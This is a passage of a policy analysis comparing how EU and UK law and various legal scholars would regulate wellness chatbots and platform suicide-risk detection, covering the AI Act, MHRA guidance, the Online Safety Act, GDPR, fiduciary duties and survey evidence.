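The EU's 2024 AI Act applies to AI products whether or not they are medical, but it affects text-only wellness chatbots less than its reputation suggests.

| Part of the AI Act | Does it apply to a text-based wellness chatbot? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users they are talking to an AI | Yes | August 2026 |
| Ban on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability | Yes, but a breach is hard to prove | February 2025 |
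| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools | No, because it covers only biometric data | February 2025 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | Not normally | December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for regulated products | Only if it is a device that needs outside approval | August 2028 |

The AI Act's disclosure rule resembles the one in California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, but the Act has no equivalent of California's crisis protocol. A company that tells users they are talking to a machine complies with the disclosure rule even if its chatbot does nothing when a user mentions suicide.

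The ban on exploiting vulnerability is potentially much stronger. It covers AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behavior and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. If a companion chatbot kept a lonely 15-year-old talking by discouraging her from confiding in her parents, and she came to harm, a regulator would have a good case. It would have a weak case against a chatbot that only missed a warning sign, because failing to notice distress isn't exploiting it. It is also uncertain whether the ban protects lonely adults, because loneliness is not obviously a disability or the kind of social situation the act describes.

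Gennari and Palmieri worry that companion chatbots could escape the ban, because it applies to AI systems and they classify these chatbots as general-purpose AI models. This loophole is probably smaller than they fear, because the act distinguishes a model from the system a company builds with it, and a chatbot with an interface and users is a system.

The act defines an emotion-recognition system as software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. This would include a companion that detects sadness in a user's voice, but not a chatbot that detects it from typed words. The voice companion would face high-risk duties from December 2027. School monitoring software like Gaggle would also fall outside the act's ban on emotion recognition in schools, and the ban also has an exception for medical and safety reasons.

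High-risk duties include managing risks, controlling data quality and providing human oversight. They were due to begin in August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products, but in July 2026 the EU postponed both dates. The delay may matter more to crisis services than to wellness chatbots, most of which would not have been covered even on the original dates. The listed uses include software that classifies emergency calls or decides who gets emergency help first, which could cover an algorithm like Crisis Text Line's.

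Under separate rules, companies that develop the largest general-purpose models must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents, which under the act include a person's death, to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI might therefore have to tell a European regulator about a death that it would not have to report to the FDA. A small company that builds a companion on someone else's model normally has no such duty. Gennari and Palmieri suggest that the Commission could extend the duties to models behind popular companions by designating those models as a systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users.

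### The UK's test for mental-health software

The UK is not bound by the AI Act, and Great Britain still bases its medical-device rules on older EU directives. Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation, so a therapy chatbot can face different rules in Belfast and Liverpool. Britain has the advantage of unusually detailed guidance from its medicines regulator, the MHRA, on how the law applies to mental-health software.

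The MHRA's *Digital Mental Health Technology* classifies a product as a device based on whether it has a medical purpose and whether its software does enough to qualify. A medical purpose requires a clinical task aimed at a clinical condition or symptom. An app that tracks anxiety levels has a medical purpose, unlike one that tracks an athlete's mental performance. The guidance, last updated in July 2026, names "AI therapist" as an example of treatment and includes software that teaches coping skills or predicts a crisis.

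Developers are less able to avoid regulation by not naming an illness in Britain than in the United States. In Britain, an app for "low mood" has a medical purpose if its presentation implies that it could be for people whose symptoms are serious enough to diagnose. One sign of this is that the app gives people a standard depression questionnaire and lets them continue whatever their score. Another is that the National Health Service recommends the app.

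Of the three app store descriptions in the American example, "Supports emotional balance" would probably still keep a chatbot outside device law in the EU and UK, unless the rest of the product suggested otherwise. "Treats depression" would make it a device. "Helps people with diagnosed depression practice skills" most likely would too, although the FDA would probably leave that chatbot alone.

There are two drawbacks. First, a company could stay outside the rules by removing the questionnaire, although the Sona study suggests questionnaires are one of the better ways to find users at risk. Second, software that counts as a device may not get much scrutiny. Britain's older rules put a lot of software in class I, whose makers certify their own products and register them with the MHRA. A therapy chatbot could therefore be a regulated device in Britain without anyone outside the company having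 tested it.

The MHRA's test also depends on intended purpose, although its guidance recommends checking what typical users understand and how they use a product. That might give the MHRA an argument about general-purpose chatbots, but the guidance doesn't single them out. The second phase of the MHRA's work on mental-health technology began in May 2026 and will run until autumn 2028.

### Does the Online Safety Act reach chatbots?

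The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to reduce illegal content, including content that illegally encourages suicide, and to protect children from material that promotes suicide or self-harm. Parliament wrote it mainly for social media and search engines. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, says it covers a chatbot only if the service lets users interact with one another, searches the internet or publishes pornography (RPC, *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots*, 2026). Many stand-alone chatbots do none of these things and so fall outside the Act.

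Coverage therefore depends on features that have little to do with the danger a tool poses to its users. A companion service on which people share the characters they create is probably covered, and a general-purpose chatbot's web-search function may be too. A wellness app whose chatbot talks privately with one user at a time is not covered, even if many of its users are in crisis.

The UK government moved to close this gap after a scandal about sexualized images rather than suicide. People had used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to create these images of women and children without consent, and Ofcom admitted that it lacked the power to deal with the chatbot. The government then promised to make all chatbot providers follow the rules on illegal content, according to Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*.

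The Crime and Policing Act became law on April 29, 2026, and chatbots were "set to be brought into scope," according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’* reported that the government had designed its amendment to let ministers impose duties on chatbots outside the existing law. A stand-alone chatbot comes under the new duties only when ministers use that power. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, passed the same day, also gives the government new powers over online safety, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*.

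Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, objected that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate a law that is already too prescriptive. The objection has some merit, because duties designed for removing users' posts are hard to apply to replies that a chatbot generates on demand. Rules on illegal content would also address only the worst conversations, so they could apply to a chatbot that encourages suicide but not to one that answers a suicidal user with cheerful advice about sleep.

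### Which American gaps are narrower in Europe?

Privacy is the clearest difference. Crisis Text Line relied on its terms of service to share conversations with Loris, with identifying details removed. Under the GDPR, conversations remain personal data if someone could reasonably identify the people in them, so the charity would have needed a much better justification. Being a nonprofit would not have helped, as Samaritans discovered. European regulators can order an organization to stop using data and fine it up to 4% of its worldwide revenue for the most serious violations.

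Compensation should also become easier to get in the EU. A new product liability directive treats software as a product, which settles a question that American courts are still considering in the cases against OpenAI. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Gennari and Palmieri note that judges will also be able to presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof extremely difficult. This may help less after a suicide, because the hardest question is often not technical but what the person would have done without the chatbot. The directive does not apply in Great Britain.

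Device law in both the EU and the UK still has a gap, though the UK's is somewhat narrower. A company can launch a chatbot marketed for companionship or well-being without showing a regulator that it works or that it responds safely to a suicidal user.

In the EU or the UK, Koko's crisis test would have needed explicit consent or another legal basis, because it collected information about people's mental health. But the GDPR doesn't require an ethics committee to decide whether an experiment is safe, so a company that obtained proper consent could still have tested an unproven exercise on people in crisis.

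## What do legal scholars propose, and what do their critics answer?

Several legal scholars want outside safety review, which European data protection law does not include, for platforms that detect suicide risk as well as for experiments. Most of them would borrow the rules of medicine or medical research, and much of the debate is about whether the comparison with medicine is right. The scholars wrote mainly about Facebook, before large numbers of people began confiding in chatbots.

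### Is scoring suicide risk a kind of diagnosis?

Marks makes the comparison most fully in *Emergent Medical Data*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. California law defines diagnosis as "any undertaking by any method, device, or procedure whatsoever" to establish whether a person has a physical or mental disorder.
2. Facebook's software gathers data about people and estimates their risk of suicide, much as a doctor combines symptoms and test results to estimate what is probably wrong.
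3. States allow only licensed people to diagnose, and most prohibit corporations from practicing medicine at all.
4. A company that scores suicide risk is therefore doing something close to practicing medicine without a license.

In California, practicing medicine without a license can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year's imprisonment. According to *Health Law Scholar Contends Facebook's Suicide Risk Scoring Software*, Marks also counted Facebook's calls to the police as part of practicing medicine, because they can lead to compulsory psychiatric evaluations.

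One objection is that nobody goes on Facebook to get a diagnosis. Marks answers this well by pointing out that a doctor in an emergency room can diagnose an unconscious driver who never asked for it. He is less convincing on the objection that his argument would make every worried relative an unlicensed doctor. He replies that a relative gives an occasional opinion, while Facebook assesses people systematically and on a massive scale. But a doctor who sees one patient a year is still practicing medicine, and crisis line volunteers who assess thousands of callers ordinarily are not. Scale is a good reason to regulate Facebook's system, but it doesn't make the system's output a diagnosis.

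The second premise, which compares suicide prediction to diagnosis, is also open to doubt. A suicide prediction concerns what someone may do, and a person can be in danger without having a mental disorder. Facebook said that it scored content, not people, although it had to connect a post to its author before calling the police. Marks accepts that the scoring may not be perfectly equivalent to diagnosis. His argument is more persuasive as a case for new rules than as a claim that platforms are breaking existing ones.

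### What Marks would require

In his 2019 article, Marks recommended that companies make their prediction methods more transparent and let users opt out and delete predictions about them. He also said companies should not use the predictions for advertising or share them with third parties, and should favor "soft-touch" responses, such as referrals to counseling, over police visits. Under his proposal, independent institutional review boards would approve research, and independent committees would monitor programs already in use.

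Marks has called for FDA oversight, though not in the article's conclusion. He wrote in the Washington Post in December 2018 that the agency could treat suicide prediction tools as software-based medical devices, according to *Scholar Urges FDA Oversight Of Commercial Suicide Prediction Technologies*. In *Emergent Medical Data*, he argued that the FDA's way of assessing risk, designed for physical injuries from machines such as ventilators, should also cover lost privacy and harm from police visits. This would address a weakness in the FDA's wellness policy, but the agency would still have to show that a platform intended its software for a medical purpose, which Facebook denies in its published descriptions.

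Marks took the idea of monitoring committees from clinical trials, where outside experts examine the results as they arrive and can recommend stopping the trial. In an early draft of his 2019 article, he wanted the members to include statisticians, psychiatrists, privacy experts and people who had attempted suicide, none with a financial stake in the company. He left open who would appoint and pay them, and whether companies would have to follow their advice.

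A harder problem is that such a committee would need to know what happened to the people Facebook flagged, and Facebook usually didn't know. Police departments and hospitals would have to start reporting outcomes, which is a much bigger change than appointing a committee.

Marks's early draft would have allowed suicide prediction only for users who opted in. The published article asked instead for a way to opt out, and *Emergent Medical Data* returned to opting in. Users would choose from a menu whether a platform could look for signs of suicide risk and whether it should respond by contacting friends, health professionals or first responders. The Department of Veterans Affairs had already shown that opting in was feasible with its Durkheim Project, which analyzed the social media activity of only those veterans who had agreed to take part.

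A Facebook spokeswoman said that people opted in to the scanning by using Facebook, but the company's data policy of more than 2,000 words never mentioned suicide. Marks recognized that a menu could also fail, because companies can design screens that steer people toward the choice the company prefers. He would therefore limit what companies may collect and prohibit them from penalizing users who refuse.

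He also lost confidence in extending HIPAA. In his early draft, he wanted companies to follow standards like HIPAA's, but *Emergent Medical Data* called an extension inadequate. The maximum HIPAA penalty in 2019 was about $1.7 million, less than 0.01 percent of Facebook's profit that year. HIPAA also exempts de-identified data, which researchers have repeatedly traced back to individuals.

### More monitoring or less?

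Ian Barnett and John Torous, the psychiatrist who later criticized Koko, proposed that Facebook build a separate model for each user to follow changes in that person's risk over time. Marks objected in *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that Facebook would have to keep a mental-health profile of each user indefinitely. He also doubted that the models would work, because many people attempt suicide impulsively and their past posts may contain no warning. He would limit monitoring to a few situations, such as live video of a suicide attempt.

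Marks blamed the system's errors mainly on Facebook's lack of data about actual suicide attempts. If he is right, the most direct way to improve it is to link people's posts to their medical records, which would mean more surveillance. Researchers could reduce this conflict between accuracy and privacy by recruiting volunteers, as the University of Pennsylvania study did. But volunteers may differ from the people a platform most needs to find, and suicide attempts are so rare that a study would need a great many volunteers.

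Marks's demands for openness and privacy are also in tension. He wanted Facebook to give its suicide predictions to medical researchers, but in his 2019 article he opposed sharing predictions with third parties. He presumably meant third parties such as advertisers and data brokers, so a law based on his proposals would need an exception for research.

### Treating users like research subjects

Celedonia and colleagues argue that Facebook's program was a large medical research project because the company was collecting and analyzing data on a new public health intervention. They say Facebook should therefore have obtained ethical review and informed consent, as medical research requires, before it collected sensitive data. They propose that an outside panel from various fields help with the review and that consent be a continuing process, as it is in medicine.

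The argument is weakest where it treats running a program as doing research. Facebook could say it was trying to find people in danger, not to produce the generalizable knowledge that defines research under the Common Rule. A better rule would require review of any program that can lead to a police visit to someone's home, whether or not the company calls it research.

Celedonia and colleagues compare platforms with teachers, who must report suspected child abuse but don't treat the child. They think a platform goes beyond the teacher's role when it collects and acts on users' data, and so behaves more like a mental-health provider. The boundary isn't as clear as they suggest, since a teacher also observes a child and acts on those observations. The stronger contrast is that the teacher knows the child and has a legal duty to report, while Facebook chose for itself what to look for and when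 to call the police.

They also warn that algorithms may draw attention away from help provided by people. Since 2007, Denmark has had a national network of suicide prevention clinics that offer counseling, therapy and practical support. Research linked the clinics to long-term reductions of 29% in fatal and 18% in nonfatal suicidal acts. A platform's detection software does little good if the people it identifies have no such service to go to.

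### What a duty of loyalty would change

Celedonia and colleagues would also make platforms fiduciaries, as doctors and lawyers are. A fiduciary must legally act in another person's interest, because that person has to trust someone with more knowledge and power. The legal scholar Jack Balkin applied the idea to companies that collect large amounts of personal data, which he calls information fiduciaries. Their duties would vary with the nature of the business and what the public reasonably expects of it. Marks also supports the idea and suggests stricter duties for companies that infer people's health.

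Under a duty of care, Facebook might have to show that a competent outsider had tested its suicide-prevention software for safety and effectiveness. A duty of confidentiality would restrict whom it could tell about a user's distress, and a duty of loyalty would require it to put the user's interests ahead of its own.

Loyalty would be the most disruptive of the three for a company that earns its money from advertising. If a platform's software inferred that a 19-year-old was depressed, a loyal company could not sell advertisers the chance to reach her because of it. Facebook said it never used suicide predictions for advertising, so this rule alone might cost it little. But if gloomy posts kept her on the platform longer, and she saw more advertisements as a result, a loyal company would also have to stop choosing posts for that effect, even if it had never calculated a suicide score. Its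 directors would then have to give up revenue that shareholders expect them to pursue, and a court would have to decide how much.

In a 2019 discussion at Harvard Law School, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the idea of a fiduciary relationship with users "intuitive" but asked who would decide what was in people's best interests. The question is fair, but it also suits Facebook, which already decides this for itself. The Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, a 2019 Senate bill that Congress did not pass, defined loyalty narrowly as a ban on deceptive and harmful uses of data.

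Fiduciary duties might also lead to more of the police visits that worry Marks. A doctor may be liable for doing nothing when a patient is in serious danger. If a platform owed its users a similar duty of care, its lawyers might advise it to report more of the cases it was unsure about. Lawmakers would have to define careful action, including when a company should offer help without calling anyone.

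Fiduciary duty fits chatbots better than social media. People tell a chatbot things they might otherwise tell a therapist, often in private and over several months, so the relationship is closer to the kind fiduciary law was designed for. The duty of loyalty would then apply to the conversation itself. A companion chatbot that urged a lonely user not to log off, or agreed with everything they said about their family, might keep the user subscribed but would not serve their interests. A company that sells subscriptions therefore has a conflict of interest similar to that of a company that sells advertising.

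### Toomey's reply: this is emergency work

The sharpest reply to Marks comes from the law professor James Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don’t Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, which responds to the early draft and a newspaper article. His main argument has four steps:

1. When someone is in immediate danger, another person has to reach them. This is emergency work, not medicine, and the police are the best-placed public employees to do it.
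2. The police now depend on worried friends, relatives and strangers, who miss many people in danger and raise many false alarms.
3. Facebook's software does the same job as these bystanders, and could do it better because it has information they lack.
4. Health privacy law doesn't apply to a relative who calls the police, so it shouldn't apply to Facebook.

Toomey once worked for the Cornell University police, where welfare checks were a large part of the night's work. He knew of none that had escalated dangerously and was confident that some had saved lives. His experience helps balance Marks's cases, which went badly enough to make the news, but one campus police department isn't typical of the country. Neither man had figures on how often welfare checks end in harm.

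As the bystander comparison shows, people already make mistakes when they report a suicide risk, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfect software. But Toomey goes further and argues that an algorithm only slightly better than bystanders would be an improvement. That would be true if the software replaced bystanders' calls, but it adds to them. If it leads to 1,000 more police visits and 750 of the people visited are not in danger, those 750 are worse off even if relatives' calls are wrong more often. The useful comparison is between the good and the harm that the additional visits do.

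A relative also knows the person and calls about one emergency, while a platform examines everyone's posts and can keep the results. Toomey's argument may justify a phone call to the police, but not using the system's results for other purposes or keeping its accuracy secret. It also covers only immediate danger, not how a chatbot company should respond to someone who has been slowly getting worse for months.

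Toomey's objection to opting in is more persuasive. He expects people who decline monitoring to be more likely to be suicidal than those who accept it, although he admits the evidence could go either way. OpenAI's trusted contacts have the same limitation. Toomey also denies that people have a right to attempt suicide without interference, so in his view monitoring doesn't violate their autonomy. But someone might refuse monitoring because police once handcuffed them during a crisis, and still welcome a call from a counselor. Marks's menu would let that person refuse the police without refusing all help.

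Toomey, like Marks, wants data on actual suicide outcomes, but he thinks Facebook should keep running the program without medical regulation until the data are available. His view naturally suggests, though he never says so outright, that demanding proof first would lead to more deaths. Whether it would depends on whether the program works, which nobody knows.

The proof would also be hard to get. About 47,000 Americans were dying by suicide each year when Marks wrote. At that rate, a randomized trial in the general population would need about ten million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in deaths over a year. To detect the same reduction in suicide attempts, at the rate Marks cites, it would need roughly 260,000 people in each group and a reliable way to learn of attempts. A small charity could not run a trial of that size, though Facebook could, so a rule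 requiring evidence of fewer deaths before launch would keep most small services from starting, including any that worked.

### Whose view of suicide does the software apply?

Philosophers have raised a more basic objection. Kennedy and Ramirez, in *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, accept that suicide is often a tragic result of mental illness and that preventing such deaths is a worthy goal. But they reject the assumption, which they call the Orthodox View, that a wish to die is always irrational and a sign of illness. Their argument against detection software is as follows:

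1. To build the software, a company must decide what counts as suicide risk, which posts are examples of it, and what should happen to the people it flags.
2. These decisions depend on moral judgments about when a wish to die is irrational and when others should intervene.
3. Reasonable people disagree about these judgments, both within and between cultures.
4. A company that uses one system worldwide therefore imposes one moral view on all its users.

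They conclude that algorithms are unsuitable for predicting suicide. Their evidence for the third premise includes differences in support for physician-assisted death among ethnic groups in California, and a survey in which Korean students tended to think that suicide was preventable but that people had no right to prevent it.

The first two premises are largely correct, and they help explain why publishing a system's code would not settle the argument about it. Facebook's model, for instance, learned from its reviewers' judgments. The third premise supports the conclusion less well. Attitudes to assisted death mostly concern seriously ill people who make a considered request, often under a law that requires doctors to assess them. These attitudes don't show that a distressed teenager who posts online wants to be left alone, and a survey of Korean students doesn't show what any particular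 Korean user wants.

The argument would also apply to a friend who phones, a crisis-line volunteer and an officer talking to someone on a bridge, who all assume that they should try to prevent a death. A company that does nothing is also making a moral choice. Kennedy and Ramirez object particularly to a single company making this choice for millions of people. That is a fair concern about police visits, but it is much less serious when the software only displays a helpline number, because a user who disagrees can ignore it.

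Their standard would also require companies to know more about their users, because it depends on whether a person is lucid, understands their situation correctly, and is acting in line with their long-held values. No company can judge that from one post, and Facebook left out data about individual users to protect their privacy. To respect each person's values more closely, it would need the kind of profile that Marks opposes. A human counselor can ask the person directly, which is a good reason to have one respond to an alert before the police do.

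Kennedy and Ramirez extend their criticism to systems that don't identify individuals. In 2018 Canada's public health agency announced a pilot project to predict regional suicide rates from anonymous social media data, to help the government decide where to send resources. The project was still based on the assumption that suicide should be prevented, but it forced nothing on any individual, and residents wouldn't have to agree on the ethics of suicide for their town to get another mental health clinic.

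### Medicine's own recommendations

Applying medical standards to platforms requires knowing what those standards are. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty* (McKernan, Clayton and Walsh, 2018) makes recommendations for hospitals that use AI to predict suicide. Colin Walsh had led the Vanderbilt prediction study, so the advice came partly from someone who built these models.

McKernan and colleagues group their recommendations under communication, consent and controls. Hospitals would consult patients, bereaved families and staff before introducing a system. Patients capable of making their own decisions could opt out of AI monitoring, even if this made the system more complicated to run. Consent would expire, and hospitals would ask for it again each year as the technology changed. A panel from several disciplines would oversee the system, and clinicians could correct its mistakes. The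 hospital would record the system's successes and failures and evaluate it for as long as it was in use.

These recommendations are less strict than the early draft that Toomey attacked, because they let a hospital monitor patients who have not opted out. They were also only recommendations, and McKernan and colleagues wrote that medicine had no broadly accepted guidelines for using AI this way. They added that even the top 1% of patients by risk could mean thousands of people in a large hospital system, more than existing procedures could handle. Copying medicine's rules in 2018 would therefore have left many of the important questions open for platforms too.

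Hospital clinicians can also examine a flagged patient, read the records and learn what happens next, which gives an oversight panel something to review. Platforms can't easily copy this. A chatbot company could do some of it by employing clinicians, as Grow Therapy does, but most consumer chatbots have no one to correct the software's judgment about a particular person.

### What young people and professionals want

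Scholars on both sides make claims about what users would accept, but few have asked users. Robinson, Thorn and colleagues (2023), in *The steps that young people and suicide prevention professionals think*, surveyed 43 young people in Australia and 23 suicide prevention professionals from several countries. The survey was part of a larger study that used the Delphi method to find out where experts agree. The young people counted as experts, and 81% of them had their own experience of self-harm or suicide.

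| Proposal for social media | Professionals who agreed | Young people who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to identify users at risk | 64% | 67% |
| Use AI to send resources to users at risk | 73% | 74% |
| Never use AI to detect risk and intervene, because it is unethical | 27% | 37% |
| Let users name people to contact in a crisis | 55% | 86% |
| Report users at risk to the police, whatever the local law | 18% | 37% |
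| Require companies to report users at immediate risk to police or other emergency services | 67% | 74% |
| Have government regulate companies independently | 57% | 49% |

Most people in both groups supported detection, which fits poorly with Marks's view that platforms should do less of it. But more than a third of the young people called AI detection and intervention unethical, so users are divided. The answers about police changed a lot with the wording. Few people wanted companies to report everyone at risk regardless of local law, but most supported a duty to report immediate danger when the question also mentioned other emergency services. Toomey and Marks could each cite different answers to support their views.

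The groups differed most clearly on chosen contacts, which were far more popular with the young people. OpenAI later introduced a similar feature for adults. The survey was small, and the researchers recruited the young people through Instagram advertisements, so the percentages can't represent young Australians in general. The questions were also about social media, not chatbots.

In *Social Media Suicide Watch Privacy vs. Beneficence*, a 2025 paper, the medical student Katherine Prothro proposes giving users a similar choice. An app that detects a suicidal post would first tell the person who wrote it, then offer a helpline, emergency services or a trusted contact. Users could also agree in advance to let the app alert their psychiatrist. Samaritans Radar did not tell people that it had flagged their posts or ask their permission. Prothro also wants studies to prove that such apps reduce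 suicide attempts before they are introduced, which would raise the problem of sample size again. A smaller trial could at least test whether people understood the alert, accepted help or felt worse.

### The proposals side by side

The scholars say little about enforcement, so the table lists the most likely enforcers. Most of the proposals would need new legislation.

| Proposal | Gap it would narrow | Likely enforcer | Main cost | Effect on a small nonprofit |
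|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review before launch | Unreviewed interventions on people in distress | Federal health department | Delay and reviewers' fees | Manageable if several services share a board |
| Independent monitoring committee | Unknown errors and outcomes | Federal or state health agency | Getting outcomes from police and hospitals | Heavy for a service working alone |
| FDA oversight | No proof of safety or benefit before launch | FDA | Clinical trials and long reviews | Could force it to close |
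| Published methods and error rates | Outsiders cannot check accuracy | State attorneys general | Testing, and some risk of evasion | Modest if it can use a shared test |
| Opting in | Users do not know that software is assessing them | State attorneys general | Missing people who never opt in | An extra step may drive away people in crisis |
| Ban on commercial use | Companies can profit from signs of distress | State attorneys general, and the Federal Trade Commission for companies | Lost income | Little, unless it licenses its data |
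| Fiduciary duties | No general duty of loyalty or confidentiality | Courts | Conflict with advertising, and uncertain liability | Few conflicts of interest, but costly lawsuits |
| Toomey's emergency model | None; detection continues without medical rules | No new enforcer | Errors may stay hidden | No new burden |

The ban on commercial use looks like the best option for small services, since most have no advertising business to lose. At Crisis Text Line, however, it would have stopped the charity from sharing texters' data with Loris, and the charity would then have needed money from somewhere else. Marks had proposed in an early draft that the charity tell texters their data might go to Loris, about three years before the arrangement became a public scandal.

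Opt-in consent would be harder to apply to a crisis line. Marks wanted Crisis Text Line to ask texters in plain language, at first contact, whether they agreed to its suicide prediction. But the line's software uses that prediction to decide who reaches a counselor first, so a person in immediate danger who ignored the question could wait behind someone in less danger. A crisis line could reasonably rank all its texters by risk and ask for consent only before using their conversations for research or anything else outside the service.

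FDA oversight would be the most expensive option, and Woebot's closure suggests that even a well-known company can struggle with it. Exempting small organizations would help them survive, but a person in crisis can get bad advice from a small service as easily as from a large one. Basing the rules on what happens after the software raises an alarm would make more sense. A service that only offers a helpline number would have to do little more than publish its error rate. One that sends police without the person's agreement would need outside review and a record of how each visit ended. Crisis Text Line rarely calls 911, so the stricter rules would apply to only a small part of its work.
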